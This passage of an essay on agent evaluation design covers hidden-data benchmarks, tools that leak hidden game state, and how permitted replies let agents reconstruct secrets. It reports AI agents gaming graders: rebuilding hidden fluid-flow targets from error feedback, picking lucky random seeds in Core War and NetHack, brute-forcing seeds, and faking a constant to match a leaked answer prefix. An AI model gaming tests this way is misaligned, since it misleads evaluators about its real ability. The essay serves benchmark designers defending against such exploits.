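An agent may score badly in the warehouse because it lacks the demand figures or because it handles six days of connected decisions badly. Shen and colleagues separated these causes by presenting the same problems in three forms. In the first, the model reads the whole problem and returns an answer. In the second, it gets all the numbers at the start but must act through the tools, period by period. In the third, it acts through the same tools but must probe for the hidden numbers. All three forms provide Python and use the same scoring scale.

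The model was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small Alibaba model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives its scores before and after training in the third form.

| Type of problem | Written out in full | Numbers revealed, acted on step by step | Numbers hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 0.976 → 0.999 | 0.469 → 0.968 | 0.449 → 0.912 |
| Knapsack | 0.984 → 0.996 | 0.132 → 0.948 | 0.117 → 0.843 |
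| Linear programming | 0.978 → 1.000 | 0.161 → 0.732 | 0.143 → 0.661 |
| Quadratic programming | 0.975 → 1.000 | 0.168 → 0.836 | 0.162 → 0.795 |
| Routing | 0.897 → 0.965 | 0.226 → 0.889 | 0.148 → 0.866 |
| Mean | 0.962 → 0.992 | 0.231 → 0.875 | 0.204 → 0.815 |

The untrained model's mean falls by 0.731 when it has to act step by step and by another 0.027 when the numbers are hidden, so about 96% of the drop comes from acting over many steps. The linear-programming problems resemble the workshop over several periods, with a shared budget, public limits and hidden profits that change between periods. The untrained model solved these almost perfectly as written problems (0.978), but scored 0.161 when it had to carry out a plan and 0.143 when it also had to look up the profits.

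In one run, for example, the untrained model probed all eight items in a seven-period task and wrote code to choose among them, but it optimized each period separately. It used 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three periods and scored 0. The trained model planned all seven periods together and scored 1. The untrained model also did worse on longer tasks, scoring 0.432 on knapsack problems with 6 items and 5 periods and 0.085 on those with 11 items and 11 periods, although the longer problems also had more hidden numbers.

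Hiding data matters, but it couldn't lower the untrained model's score much, because that score was already close to the bottom of the scale when the model had all the numbers. The trained model's score had more room to fall, and hiding the numbers accounted for 0.060 of its total drop of 0.177, or about a third. In two of the five problem types, hiding the numbers lowered the trained model's score more than acting step by step did. On knapsack problems, acting step by step lowered it by 0.048, and hiding the numbers lowered it by another 0.105. As agents get better at carrying out plans, missing data may account for more of the remaining difficulty.

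The data in these environments are also unusually easy to get. The catalogue lists every item, and one probe usually returns an exact series of numbers for the whole task. In *STOCKTAKE*, by contrast, the readings are noisy, and the agent can't be certain how long a queue will last, however many port reports it gets. Hiding the data could therefore hurt the agent's performance much more there.

The evidence comes mainly from one 35-billion-parameter model, one training run and one evaluation seed. Alibaba's larger Qwen3.7-Max averaged 0.999 on the first form and 0.429 on the third, so a stronger model also has a large gap. Shen and colleagues don't report its score on the second form, so it is unclear how much of that gap came from the hidden numbers. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

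The effect of the training itself looks fairly solid. The model improved on knapsack, linear programming and quadratic programming, none of which were among the training problems. On a separate benchmark by some of the same researchers, which simulates a year of online retail, its average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844.

### Data that are hard to find

Hiding data adds more difficulty when the agent has to work out what to look for. *GSM-AGENT* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes school arithmetic word problems and moves their premises into a searchable database. Suppose Natalia buys three bags of flour at $4 each and pays with a $20 note, and the question is how much change she gets. The agent would receive only the question. The number of bags, the price and the amount paid would each be in a separate document, such as a receipt, among about 32,000 others.

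The agent has two tools. `Search` returns the five documents that best match a query, and `NextPage` returns the next five, up to a total of 100. Searching for the name alone would often be enough to find the right document, so Zhu and colleagues removed the name from the text of 30% of the documents. The name remains in a label that the agent sees after retrieving the document, so the agent can still confirm that it has the right one.

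Newer models have since replaced all those tested. OpenAI's o3 answered 68.46% of the questions correctly, GPT-5 66.78%, Grok-4 53.00%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.33% and Llama-4-Scout 12.54%. GPT-5 scored about 33 percentage points higher when its prompt included the necessary documents. The documents and the arithmetic are the same in both settings, so the difference comes from having to find the information.

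Some models searched very little. DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one tool call per question, while o3 averaged 13. When Zhu and colleagues told three weaker models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy was more closely related to how often a model returned to a topic it had searched earlier than to how much it searched. Database size also affected accuracy, and o3 scored 81% when the database held only a quarter of the problems.

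A low score can also reflect a misunderstanding about where the data are. Claude often asked the user for the missing facts, which would be reasonable in an office but earns nothing here. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 18.67% with the standard prompt and 51.50% with a prompt that included worked examples. (In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a simulated human operator does hold the missing facts, so asking is the right approach.)

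The hidden premises weren't always necessary. GPT-5 found all the relevant documents for only 52% of the questions but answered 67% correctly, so it must have answered at least 15% of the questions without the full set. Some premises may have been irrelevant to the answer, and some documents may have revealed facts from others, although a language model had checked for this. Designers can use the same comparison to test whether an agent needs the data they hide.

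*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also attributes agents' limited knowledge of their environments mainly to too little exploration rather than poor recall. It suggests that developers optimise agents to finish tasks in few steps, which discourages exploration. This explanation fits the arithmetic results better than the warehouse results, probably because the warehouse catalogue lists exactly what the agent can probe.

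### Learning only from results

In *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026), the agent makes one decision in each of 100 periods and learns about the hidden data from the results. It has no separate tools for probing that data. Its other tools return information it is allowed to know anyway, such as its budget and earlier results.

| Task | Hidden | Feedback after a decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
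| Procurement | How effective each product is | How many workers the purchase supports | Best purchase in any period, relative to the optimum |
| Scheduling | Which tasks suit which workers, and which tasks they prefer | Up to five worker–task pairs that would both rather be matched with each other | How few such pairs remain in the final assignment, compared with a random one |
| Pricing | How customers respond to prices, which changes over time | Sales and profit | Profit in the last 50 periods, relative to the optimum |

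The scoring rule determines whether a bad experiment lowers the score. In the procurement task, a bad purchase uses up one period but doesn't lower the score, because only the best purchase counts. In the pricing task, experiments in the first 50 periods don't affect the score, but every badly chosen price after that lowers it.

The feedback in the procurement task combines many hidden numbers. With two product categories, the number of workers supported is the square root of the two categories' total effectiveness values multiplied together. Suppose an agent buys four laptops of type A and four desks, each with an effectiveness of 1. This supports √(4 × 4) = 4 workers. If it replaces the laptops with four of type B, each with an effectiveness of 4, the number rises to √(16 × 4) = 8. The agent can tell that B is better, but it doesn't know the formula, so it can't conclude that B is four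 times as effective.

Strong models can still learn a lot this way. At the hardest level, with 100 products, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6 out of 100 on procurement and found the best possible purchase in 8 of 12 problems. It scored 86.1 on scheduling and 71.9 on pricing. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 9.0, 3.2 and 46.7 respectively on the same three tasks. The newest model in the comparison dates from November 2025, so current models may well do better.

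As in the warehouse, some of the difficulty lay in using information the agents already had. In the scheduling task, weaker models often proposed assignments that repeated a mistake identified in earlier feedback. On the hardest problems, repeating these mistakes correlated strongly with low scores across the eight models (R² = 0.86). In the procurement task, models without a reasoning mode more often exceeded the budget or left more of it unspent, even though they could see every price.

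A designer can also vary how much the agent learns before its first trial. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (2026) asks agents to find good settings for a function whose formula they can't see. In one condition, agents learn from the prompt that exactly four of the twelve parameters matter, but not which four. In another, they learn only the function's general shape. Neither prompt reveals the optimum. A designer could do the same for procurement by disclosing the effectiveness of the laptops but not the desks, then counting how many fewer trials the agent needs to find the best purchase.

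## Tools that read hidden state for the agent

Hiding data from an agent achieves little if the agent's tools can read and act on that data. A tool usually runs inside the evaluation environment, alongside the hidden state, and a programmer may let it use that state to make a command more convenient. The tool can then do the reasoning that the test was meant to measure, even if the agent's prompt contains no hidden facts.

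The best evidence comes from Minecraft, a game in which players dig through a world of blocks for materials. Diamonds are rare and deep underground, so finding one normally takes a long search. Many language-model agents play through commands such as `mineBlock`, which researchers often build on the open-source library Mineflayer. The game server sends the player's program all the blocks in the surrounding area, including buried ones. `mineBlock` searches these blocks for the requested type without checking whether the player could see them. An agent standing in a meadow can therefore ask for diamond ore, and the command takes it to ore it has never seen.

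*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a command that reads hidden state as part of the agent, because the command chooses the target and the route. The score then measures the language model and its tools together, and it can't show whether either one searched for the diamond.

### Three read sites

Facts about the world can reach an agent at three points, which Yi and colleagues call read sites. The push site covers what the environment adds to the model's input without a request, such as a list of nearby blocks. The query site covers what the model requests, such as the location of the nearest iron. The tool site covers what a command reads while it runs and anything it returns afterwards.

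Designers have mostly restricted what the model receives as input. Yi and colleagues read the published code of five research systems whose agents use commands like `mineBlock`. Three restrict what the environment pushes to the model, but in all five the tools choose targets from blocks the agent may never have seen.

A rule that covers the tools can still be too loose. *MineNPC-Task* (Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tasks based on requests from experienced players, forbids cheat commands, access to the full map and scans beyond the loaded area. It uses the loaded area as a practical substitute for line of sight, so buried ore near the player counts as known. This hardly matters for a request such as "collect 20 oak logs", but it could matter a lot for one to find diamonds.

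Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, report a run in which four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents wrote their own programs with the Mineflayer library. Faldor and colleagues disclose that the library gave the agents the exact positions of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state. Between fights, the agents looked up the number of the dragon's current behaviour phase and used what they learned to write rules for when to approach it. Their instructions allowed this, since they permitted any means within survival mode, the game's ordinary way of playing. The run is good evidence that agents can coordinate and write working programs for more than a day, but weaker evidence that they can find things, because the library gave them the positions of blocks they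 could not see.

In one part of the run, the agents did have to locate something from indirect signs. The portal to the dragon was about 1.3 km away, presumably far outside the area that Mineflayer had loaded. A player can throw an Eye of Ender, an item that flies towards the nearest portal site. One agent threw two from different places, recorded their flights and calculated where the two lines crossed. That point was 43 metres from the portal room.

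### Evidence closure

Yi and colleagues propose a condition that covers all three read sites. An agent system is evidence-closed if each of its decisions depends on the world only through evidence the agent holds. These decisions include what the environment shows the model, how the environment answers queries, and which targets, routes and reports a tool produces. The evidence consists of the facts the access rule has admitted so far, the agent's own state (such as its health and inventory) and any pictures the agent has requested.

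An equivalent statement is easier to test. Suppose the same agent has collected exactly the same evidence in two worlds, x and x′. Then for every possible decision d,

P(d in world x) = P(d in world x′)

For example, suppose the nearest diamond is to the east in world x and to the west in world x′, and the agent has seen neither diamond. A closed tool is equally likely to go east in both worlds. The usual `mineBlock` goes east in x and west in x′, so its decision depends on a fact the agent has no evidence for. The statement uses probabilities because models and tools may choose partly at random.

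Closure restricts decisions but doesn't change how the world works. An agent can still fall into lava it hasn't noticed. Similarly, `place_order` at the importer's desk has to read the event tape to calculate how many units the supplier ships. This is harmless as long as the hidden fact affects only what happens and the agent learns about it from the result.

A closed tool also has to work with incomplete information. In *EviCraft*, every position in the world is a known block, known air or unknown. The route planner may plan a path through unknown positions, but it stops before the first one and replans using what the agent can see from there.

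### The same agents under two access rules

Yi and colleagues measured the effect of the leak by running the same agents under two access rules. Under the seen-only rule, the server casts rays in all directions from the player's eye, up to 64 blocks, and records the first surface each ray hits. It also records what the player touches or digs up, and drops a record after 20 seconds of game time if the player hasn't seen the block again. Standard access reproduces what ordinary Mineflayer tools can read, which is every block and creature in the loaded area, down to the bottom of the world.

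Six language models each played in ten worlds, five times per world under each rule, for 600 runs per task. The prompts, commands and starting worlds were the same under both rules. In the main task, Survival, the agent has an hour of game time to progress through 22 milestones worth 10 to 300 points. The first is a wooden log and the last is an active portal to the dragon's region. The score is the value of the highest milestone reached.

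Three mid-sized models (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash) reached the diamond in 32–40% of runs under the seen-only rule and in 76–94% with standard access, which raised their average scores by 32 to 40 points. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the diamond in 72% of its seen-only runs, but only 12% of those runs reached obsidian and none entered the Nether, the region that comes next. With standard access, 82% reached obsidian and 52% entered the Nether. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained only 10 points, which could be chance. It seldom got far enough for a diamond's location to be useful.

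These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Kimi K3.1 Pro averaged 154.4 points under the seen-only rule, while the three mid-sized models averaged between 168.6 and 177.8 with standard access. Someone comparing scores from two papers that gave agents different tools could easily conclude that the weaker models were better at Minecraft.

When Yi and colleagues doubled DeepSeek's time under the seen-only rule, its diamond rate rose from 32% to 46%, but its score was still about 30 points below what it achieved with standard access in half the time.

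Yi and colleagues also tested people to check whether the seen-only rule hides too much. They placed 30 volunteers in a cave with an iron pickaxe and supplies and asked them to make a diamond pickaxe. The volunteers used the agent's commands and had only the facts that the rule allowed the agent, and 22 succeeded. DeepSeek succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts under the seen-only rule and in all 30 with standard access. The comparison between people and the model isn't perfectly fair, because the people saw the facts as a three-dimensional picture and the model received them as data. But the volunteers' results show that a good searcher can usually find a diamond with the information available.

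The rule is generous in some ways, since the agent sees in every direction, even in the dark, and never mistakes one kind of block for another. DeepSeek's diamond rate fell to 10% when its view was narrowed to a 110-degree cone.

### Opening only the tools

The two rules differ in range, memory, and whether the agent can see through rock, so Yi and colleagues changed one of these at a time for two of the models. They also tried a mixed rule, which applies most directly to systems with clean inputs. Under this rule, the environment's messages to the model and the results of the model's own queries were limited to what the seen-only rule allowed, but the tools could read the loaded area.

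| Access | DeepSeek: score | DeepSeek: reached diamond | GLM: score | GLM: reached diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen-only everywhere | 139.6 | 32% | 136.4 | 32% |
| Standard access for tools only | 165.6 | 80% | 168.0 | 88% |
| Seen-only, but rock is transparent | 174.2 | 86% | 167.4 | 76% |
| Standard access everywhere | 176.8 | 90% | 168.6 | 76% |

Letting only the tools read hidden state closed 70% of DeepSeek's gap, or (165.6 − 139.6) / (176.8 − 139.6), with a 95% interval from 48% to 92%. For GLM it closed 98%, with an interval from 81% to 121%. So an agent could get most of the advantage through its tools even when its observations and queries revealed no hidden state. Making rock transparent closed 93% of DeepSeek's gap and 96% of GLM's, so range and memory probably matter little.

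A good part of the tools' effect comes from one command, which tells the player to tunnel until it finds a certain kind of block. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to this command, the tool returned a target's coordinates before digging any blocks. So the tools gave the model some hidden facts in their replies, in addition to using such facts internally. When Yi and colleagues restricted only this lookup to blocks the agent had seen, the recovered share fell from 0.70 to 0.48. The intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

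Yi and colleagues don't report the reverse case, in which the tools are restricted but the model's observations and queries are open. A model that can query the coordinates of a diamond might also recover most of the gap. The experiment therefore shows that restricting the model's observations and queries isn't enough, without establishing that hidden state matters only when tools read it.

### Tasks that need nothing hidden

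If the advantage comes from hidden facts, it should disappear when a task doesn't depend on any. Yi and colleagues split the Survival task into eleven stages and ran DeepSeek on each one separately, with the necessary supplies. Five stages, such as gathering wood or building a portal from obsidian the agent already has, don't require finding a hidden target. DeepSeek completed these in 148 of 150 attempts under the seen-only rule and 149 of 150 with standard access. In the five stages where it had to find something, such as iron, a diamond or a fortress, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts under the seen-only rule and 125 of 150 with standard access.

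The remaining stage is a fight that starts inside a fortress. DeepSeek won 2 of 30 attempts under the seen-only rule. With standard access, it reached its opponents sooner and won 7 of 30. It died in all the other attempts under both conditions.

In a second task, Discovery, the agent tries to collect as many different kinds of item as it can in two hours of game time. For every model except the weakest, standard access raised the number of items that depend on underground resources by 27–93%. The number that drop from ordinary surface blocks rose by only 7–15%, and the number made from surface materials changed by between −5% and +20%. An environment designer can use the same kind of comparison to find which tasks a leaky tool has made easier.

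Most of these results come from a single agent design, and the results for the separate stages come from one world. DeepSeek's gap was even larger in a second agent program that makes one tool call at a time (44 to 55 points, depending on the tools). Yi and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a stronger model might search better.

### Pairs of worlds that differ in one fact

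Scores can suggest that a tool leaks hidden state, but Yi and colleagues test for leaks more directly. They build two worlds that differ in one fact, run the same script in both and compare what the tools do. The script contains no language model, so a difference can't come from a model's choices.

In one pair of worlds, the player stands in a closed stone room with an iron pickaxe. A diamond block lies behind the wall, in a different place in each world. The script queries for known diamonds and then calls the command to collect one. Under the seen-only rule, the query finds nothing and the command mines nothing in either world. With standard access, the command mines the diamond in both.

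A tool that never worked would also mine nothing, so the test includes a control in which the player sees the diamond first. The same command then mines it even under the seen-only rule. The test also needs the run with standard access, to show that the tool would use the hidden fact if it could. Otherwise, a pair could pass only because the difference within it is irrelevant to the tool.

Other pairs test whether a tool tracks changes the agent couldn't have noticed. The player sees a sheep, then a wall blocks the view. In one of the two worlds, the sheep then moves six blocks away. The script tells the player to shear the sheep. A closed tool should go to the old position in both worlds and fail where the sheep has moved. A tool with standard access finds the sheep in both, so consistent success may indicate a leak.

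All seven cases of this kind gave the expected results. They check a few important points, such as target selection and route planning, but would miss a leak that none of the scripts triggers. Yi and colleagues therefore also list what each call reads to make its choices, and they rely on how they built the server.

### Why the rule is in the server

The simplest way to apply an access rule is to write it in the prompt, but a model can ignore it. MineLand, one of the five systems whose code Yi and colleagues read, tells the model to look up only blocks in view, but its code doesn't limit the lookups. Putting the rule in the agent's own program is safer, though someone would then have to check every new agent's code.

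Yi and colleagues put it in a modified game server. The agent runs as a separate program and can only use a small set of calls. All tools run inside the server, and they choose targets and routes from the record of admitted facts. (The data for scoring travel through another channel that the agent can't open, which is part of the wider problem of isolating files and graders.)

If every call is closed, any program the agent writes from those calls is closed too, because it can't get more information about the world than the calls return. This is only guaranteed if the agent starts with no knowledge of the particular world. It might have such knowledge here, because Yi and colleagues publish the seeds from which Minecraft generates their ten worlds, so anyone could generate a copy and look up where the diamonds are. The benchmark's rules forbid agents to carry such knowledge, but the server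 can't check whether they do.

The main disadvantage is that existing Mineflayer agents can't run on this server unchanged, because their helper functions rely on receiving all the loaded blocks. The standard-access condition therefore reproduces what those tools can read, and the original agents might have gained somewhat more or less from that access.

### A tool that suggests the next order

The same leak can easily occur in an optimisation task, because the environment often contains a solver already. The following example is constructed. Suppose a designer gives a purchasing agent a tool called `suggest_next_order`, to save it some arithmetic. (How much analysis tools should do for the sake of efficiency is a separate question.)

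As in the *STOCKTAKE* run, sales have jumped from 20 units a week to 29, because of either a promotion that will end before a new order arrives or a seasonal rise that will last. The agent's readings fit both explanations equally well. Each missing unit will cost $20 and each unsold one $1. To keep the example simple, the order has to cover only the week in which it arrives. The designer could build the tool in at least three ways.

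| What the tool uses | Suggestion if it is a promotion | Suggestion if it is a seasonal rise |
|---|---|---|
| Average sales over the last five weeks | 22 | 22 |
| The agent's readings and the exact odds | 29 | 29 |
| A solver that reads future demand | 20 | 29 |

The tool in the last row is the equivalent of `mineBlock`. The agent has seen the same evidence in both worlds, but the tool's suggestions differ, so the tool must have read something that the agent hasn't seen. An agent that follows the suggestions will do as well as someone who knows the future. Even an agent that ignores them can infer from a suggestion of 20 that the promotion will end. Barati and Hu's inventory simulator includes a solver of this kind, which receives the whole sequence of demand before it plans. They report its results only as a reference for the other methods and label its access to information "non-causal".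 The danger arises when a programmer connects such a solver to a tool because it is the easiest function to call.

The tool in the middle row is harder to judge. It works like the imaginary `recommend_order`, which returns the choice of the reference policy in *STOCKTAKE*. Deb and Krishnan have that policy place its orders through the same calls that the agent's tools use, so turning it into a tool would probably take only a few lines of code. The tool passes the test with two worlds because it doesn't use future demand. But it weighs the risks for the agent. Ordering 29 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 9 × $1 = $4.50, while ordering 20 has an expected cost of 0.5 × 9 × $20 = $90. An evaluation meant to measure this judgement can't do so if the agent has the tool.

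Evidence closure therefore prevents a tool from using hidden facts, but not from doing the agent's reasoning. The odds are a partial exception, because they are also a hidden fact. A designer can detect their use with another pair of worlds that have the same readings but different odds. If the chance of a seasonal rise is 1%, the best order is 20, because 29 is worth ordering only when that chance exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A change in the suggestion from 29 to 20 would show that the tool uses the odds. The test should use the same random numbers in both worlds. Otherwise, a policy that samples possible futures, like the one in *STOCKTAKE*, could change its choice by chance.

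The tool in the first row is the safest of the three. The stock rule in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* is a more careful version of it. The rule estimates the average and spread of demand from past sales, adds a safety margin and subtracts what is in stock or on its way. The prompt includes a warning that the rule gives all past sales equal weight and can't detect lost orders or a lasting change in demand. The agent still has to decide whether a jump in sales is temporary.

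A tool can do a lot of reasoning without spoiling the test. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, describes an agent that played the game Pokémon Blue with two such tools, one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. Both were instances of Gemini with more specialised prompts, and the puzzle tool simulated sequences of moves in its reasoning. The environment separately gave the agent selected data from the game's memory, but the reasoning inside the tools was Gemini's own. An ordinary path-finding program would have been more reliable, but its success would have revealed little about Gemini.

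A practical safeguard for `suggest_next_order` is to run it as a separate program that receives only what the agent has already received. A separate public record like *ChemWorld*'s would be a suitable input. The tool then can't read future demand, and the designer only has to decide how much of the calculation to leave to the agent.

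## What permitted answers let an agent reconstruct

Suppose the designer of the workshop example hides the dual values and checks that no tool returns them. The agent still has a planning tool, which takes the hours available in each department and returns the highest possible daily profit. The agent calls this tool four times.

| Upholstery | Polishing | Assembly | Best profit |
|---|---|---|---|
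| 4 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 | 12 | 18 | 36 |
| 4 | 13 | 18 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 19 | 37 |

Subtracting 36 from the other three results gives 0, 1.5 and 1, which are the dual values. Hiding a number doesn't protect it if an agent can compute it using permitted operations. The planning tool is more useful than the dual values because it also gives correct answers for large changes.

### Working backwards from the replies

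Instance data can leak in the same way. Suppose the hours are public, but the profit per chair, the profit per table and a fixed daily rent of 10 are hidden. The agent can test a plan and see its net profit. Making nothing returns −10, one chair returns −7 and one table returns −5, so the agent knows the rent and both profits after three tests.

With n products, the net profit is

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ − f

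where the c's are the profits per unit, the x's are the quantities and f is the rent. There are n + 1 unknowns and each test gives one linear equation, so n + 1 suitable plans recover everything. The plans have to differ in the right way. Testing one of each product, then two of each, then three of each returns −2, 6 and 14. The agent then knows that a chair and a table earn 8 together, but not how much each contributes.

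*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) applied the same counting argument to online services that sell a model's predictions but keep the model secret. A logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then turns the sum into a probability with a known formula. Anyone who gets the exact probability can reverse the formula to get the sum, so for a model with d inputs, d + 1 queries are enough to recover the weights and the constant. Returning only the predicted category slows the extraction but doesn't prevent it.

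Yes-or-no replies can also reveal a number quickly. Suppose the agent knows that each table takes two hours to polish and that the polishing capacity is between 0 and 100 hours. It can check whether the polishing department has enough capacity for a plan. It first tests a plan for 25 tables, which needs 50 hours, and the answer is no. It then tests plans that need 25 hours (no), 12.5 (no), 6.25 (yes), 9.4 (yes), 10.9 (yes) and 11.7 (yes). After these seven checks, the agent knows that the capacity is between 11.7 and 12.5 hours. If the capacity is a whole number, it is 12.

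If the check covers the whole plan, the agent may not know which department caused a rejection. But it can still trace the boundary between possible and impossible plans, which is all it needs to find the best plan. This takes few checks with two products but can take very many as the number of products grows.

A designer can get a rough upper limit on a leak by counting the possible replies. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so seven such answers can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 cases. A single profit figure reported to two decimal places can distinguish thousands.

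### Hidden targets rebuilt from errors

An agent has used this kind of reconstruction in a much larger task. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes 134 tasks in which agents work for at least 12 hours and can submit their work to a hidden grader many times. The agent works in one container (an isolated computing environment), and the grader and its data are in another.

In one task under development, agents had to predict fluid flow behind a cylinder. After each submission, the grader returned the absolute error for every test case. One agent treated these errors as equations and worked out the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a table of the answers, which scored 1.000. The best submission based on a physical model scored 0.165.

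If each case had a single hidden number, two submissions would be enough to reconstruct it, just as two calls to `verify` are enough in *A2utoLPBench*. The agent may have needed so many submissions because each error combined many numbers. The containers didn't prevent the reconstruction because the agent never had to open the grader's files.

*EdgeBench* reports finding the case during construction and stress tests and revising or excluding the affected tasks, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents do this. Shao and colleagues found no such case among 352 runs with misleading scores, most of which relied on publicly available answers. But the opportunity may have been rare. They examined each of the 36 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark, and none reveals hidden state through repeated replies. An agent that can submit hundreds of times over 12 hours has many more chances to reconstruct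 it.

### When experimenting is the intended route

The four calls to the planning tool may be a good solution or a shortcut, depending on what the test is meant to show. If it is meant to show that an agent can use a manager's tools to decide which department to extend, a competent agent should compare the results. If it is meant to show that the agent can work out from the data how chairs and tables compete for the same hours, the calls make that reasoning unnecessary.

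In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), an agent is meant to experiment to find the pairs of power lines in an electricity grid whose simultaneous failure would do the most harm. With 46 lines there are 1,035 pairs, and the agent may run an exact check on only 80 of them before it submits a ranked list of 20. Without this limit, it could check every pair and sort the results. Checking 80 pairs at random would find only about 1.5 of the worst 20 on average, so the agent has to choose its checks well.

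Two other tools rank the pairs approximately and don't use up the budget, so an agent could do fairly well by checking whatever is at the top of their lists. Mylonas and colleagues include simple programs that do this, which show how well the tools work without a language model. They also report how many of the worst pairs the agent both submitted and checked, a measure that excludes lucky guesses the agent never checked.

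The intended use of feedback in *EdgeBench* is less clear. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tried to recreate a published analysis of a gravitational wave from detector data. The grader scored the waveforms, the spectrograms and the motion of the two black holes separately. The agent made 224 submissions, 27 of which improved its best score by at least 0.1 points, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the run. At one stage the separate scores showed that the motion was the main factor limiting the total, and the agent raised the motion score from 64.2 to 89.0 by adjusting its estimate of the black holes' masses.

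This is good evidence that the agent can use feedback, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. It is weaker evidence that the agent can analyse gravitational waves, because the agent adjusted its work using scores for the same event it was analysing. Supporting that second claim would require testing the agent on another event.

The developers also checked whether long runs improve only through luck. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 for the best of six separate two-hour attempts, so accumulated experience helped. But an agent in a continuous run can learn about both the subject and the hidden test cases, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

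A useful check is whether the agent's work would still succeed on a fresh instance. A model of fluid flow might, but the table of recovered answers wouldn't. The workshop's dual values wouldn't carry over to another workshop either, although the method of finding them would. So if the agent is meant to experiment, it should be allowed to do so again on the fresh instance.

### Choosing a lucky draw

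Agents can also reconstruct the random numbers that affect their score. In one task, an agent has to write a program that wins often at Core War, a game in which programs fight for control of a simulated computer's memory. The simulator derives its random seed from a checksum of the competing programs' code. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that found this rule by reading the simulator's source. The agent then added a number to its program that changed the checksum but not the way the program played, tried different values and kept the one with the best results.

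Choosing which test to use can raise an agent's score a lot. Suppose a program wins 30% of its rounds on average and each test has 100 rounds. Its wins will typically vary by four or five from test to test, and the best of 32 tests will have about 40 wins. An agent that picked that test would seem to have written a much better program when it had only chosen a lucky test.

An agent can benefit from chance without knowing the seed if the grader keeps its best result. In an *EdgeBench* task based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed from its own program because more variation gave it a better chance of one very high score. It submitted 311 times, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484. Reporting the average would remove most of the incentive to do this, but it would also penalise an agent for its early, unfinished attempts. A better method is to run the chosen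 program again with new random numbers.

When all the hidden values come from one seed, a single observation may reveal them. Shao and colleagues describe a constructed case in which an agent had to choose repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. The agent tried about 200,000 possible seeds on its own until one reproduced the first observation exactly. It could then calculate every hidden reward and choose the best option each time, which raised the score from about 0.4 to 1.0.

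### Limits on the number of queries

A query budget is the simplest countermeasure, but it has to be smaller than the number of calls needed to answer the question, which can be fewer than the number needed to recover all the hidden values. With three calls to the planning tool, the agent couldn't measure all three dual values from scratch. It could still add an hour to each department in turn, get 36, 37.5 and 37, and see that an extra hour helps most in polishing.

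A small budget also hurts an agent that uses its queries legitimately. The agent may waste one on a typing error or have none left to check a surprising result. If the agent is meant to experiment, its score will depend partly on how efficiently it uses its queries. That is fine if real checks are expensive, as they are for engineers working on large power grids, but less so if a manager could repeat a calculation for free.

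Waiting times are a weaker form of budget. In the gravitational-wave run, the agent had to wait 120 seconds between submissions, which still allows up to 360 in 12 hours, about as many as the other agent used to recover the fluid-flow targets. A budget also achieves little if the agent can restart with the same hidden data and keep its notes.

It also does not limit work the agent does on its own computer. The agent that tried 200,000 seeds needed only one observation from the environment. Even part of an answer can let an agent check its guesses without submitting them to the grader. In another case from Luo and colleagues, an agent had been told the first six characters of the correct answer. Instead of doing the intended calculation, it made up a constant whose result began with those characters.

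### Rounding and noise

A designer can make the replies less exact instead of limiting the number of queries. If the planning tool rounds the best profit to the nearest 10, all four results in the table become 40, and the dual values seem to be lost.

But the agent can look for the point where the reply changes. If it reduces the polishing hours, the reply falls from 40 to 30 just below 11⅓ hours, where the true profit drops below 35. If it reduces the assembly hours instead, the reply changes just below 17. Cutting profit by the same amount therefore takes two-thirds of an hour of polishing or one hour of assembly, so an hour of polishing is worth 1.5 times as much as an hour of assembly. The agent can find each point fairly accurately with about six queries by repeatedly halving the interval, as it did for the polishing capacity.

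Rounding slows reconstruction, but it also hides small differences from an agent that is using the tool properly. For example, a manager comparing profits of 37 and 37.5 needs the exact figures. Rounding works best when small differences don't matter for the intended task.

Random noise has a similar weakness. Suppose the tool adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 to every reply. The difference between an extra hour of polishing and one of assembly is only 0.5, so a single pair of replies can't reliably show which is better. The agent can ask each question 32 times and average the replies, which reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.25. The tool could prevent this by returning the same noisy answer to a repeated question, but the agent could then ask about slightly different numbers of hours.

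The agent can also avoid most of the work by asking about six extra hours instead of one. The true profits are then 45 and 42, and one pair of replies is usually enough to detect a difference of 3 despite the noise. This assumes that the rates stay constant over six hours, which they do here. Noise also makes honest agents' scores less reliable, so a designer needs more runs to compare them.

### Replies that reveal only real progress

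When an agent has to submit repeatedly, the designer needs a way to keep the score meaningful. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have the same problem, because participants can see their scores on hidden data and adjust their entries.

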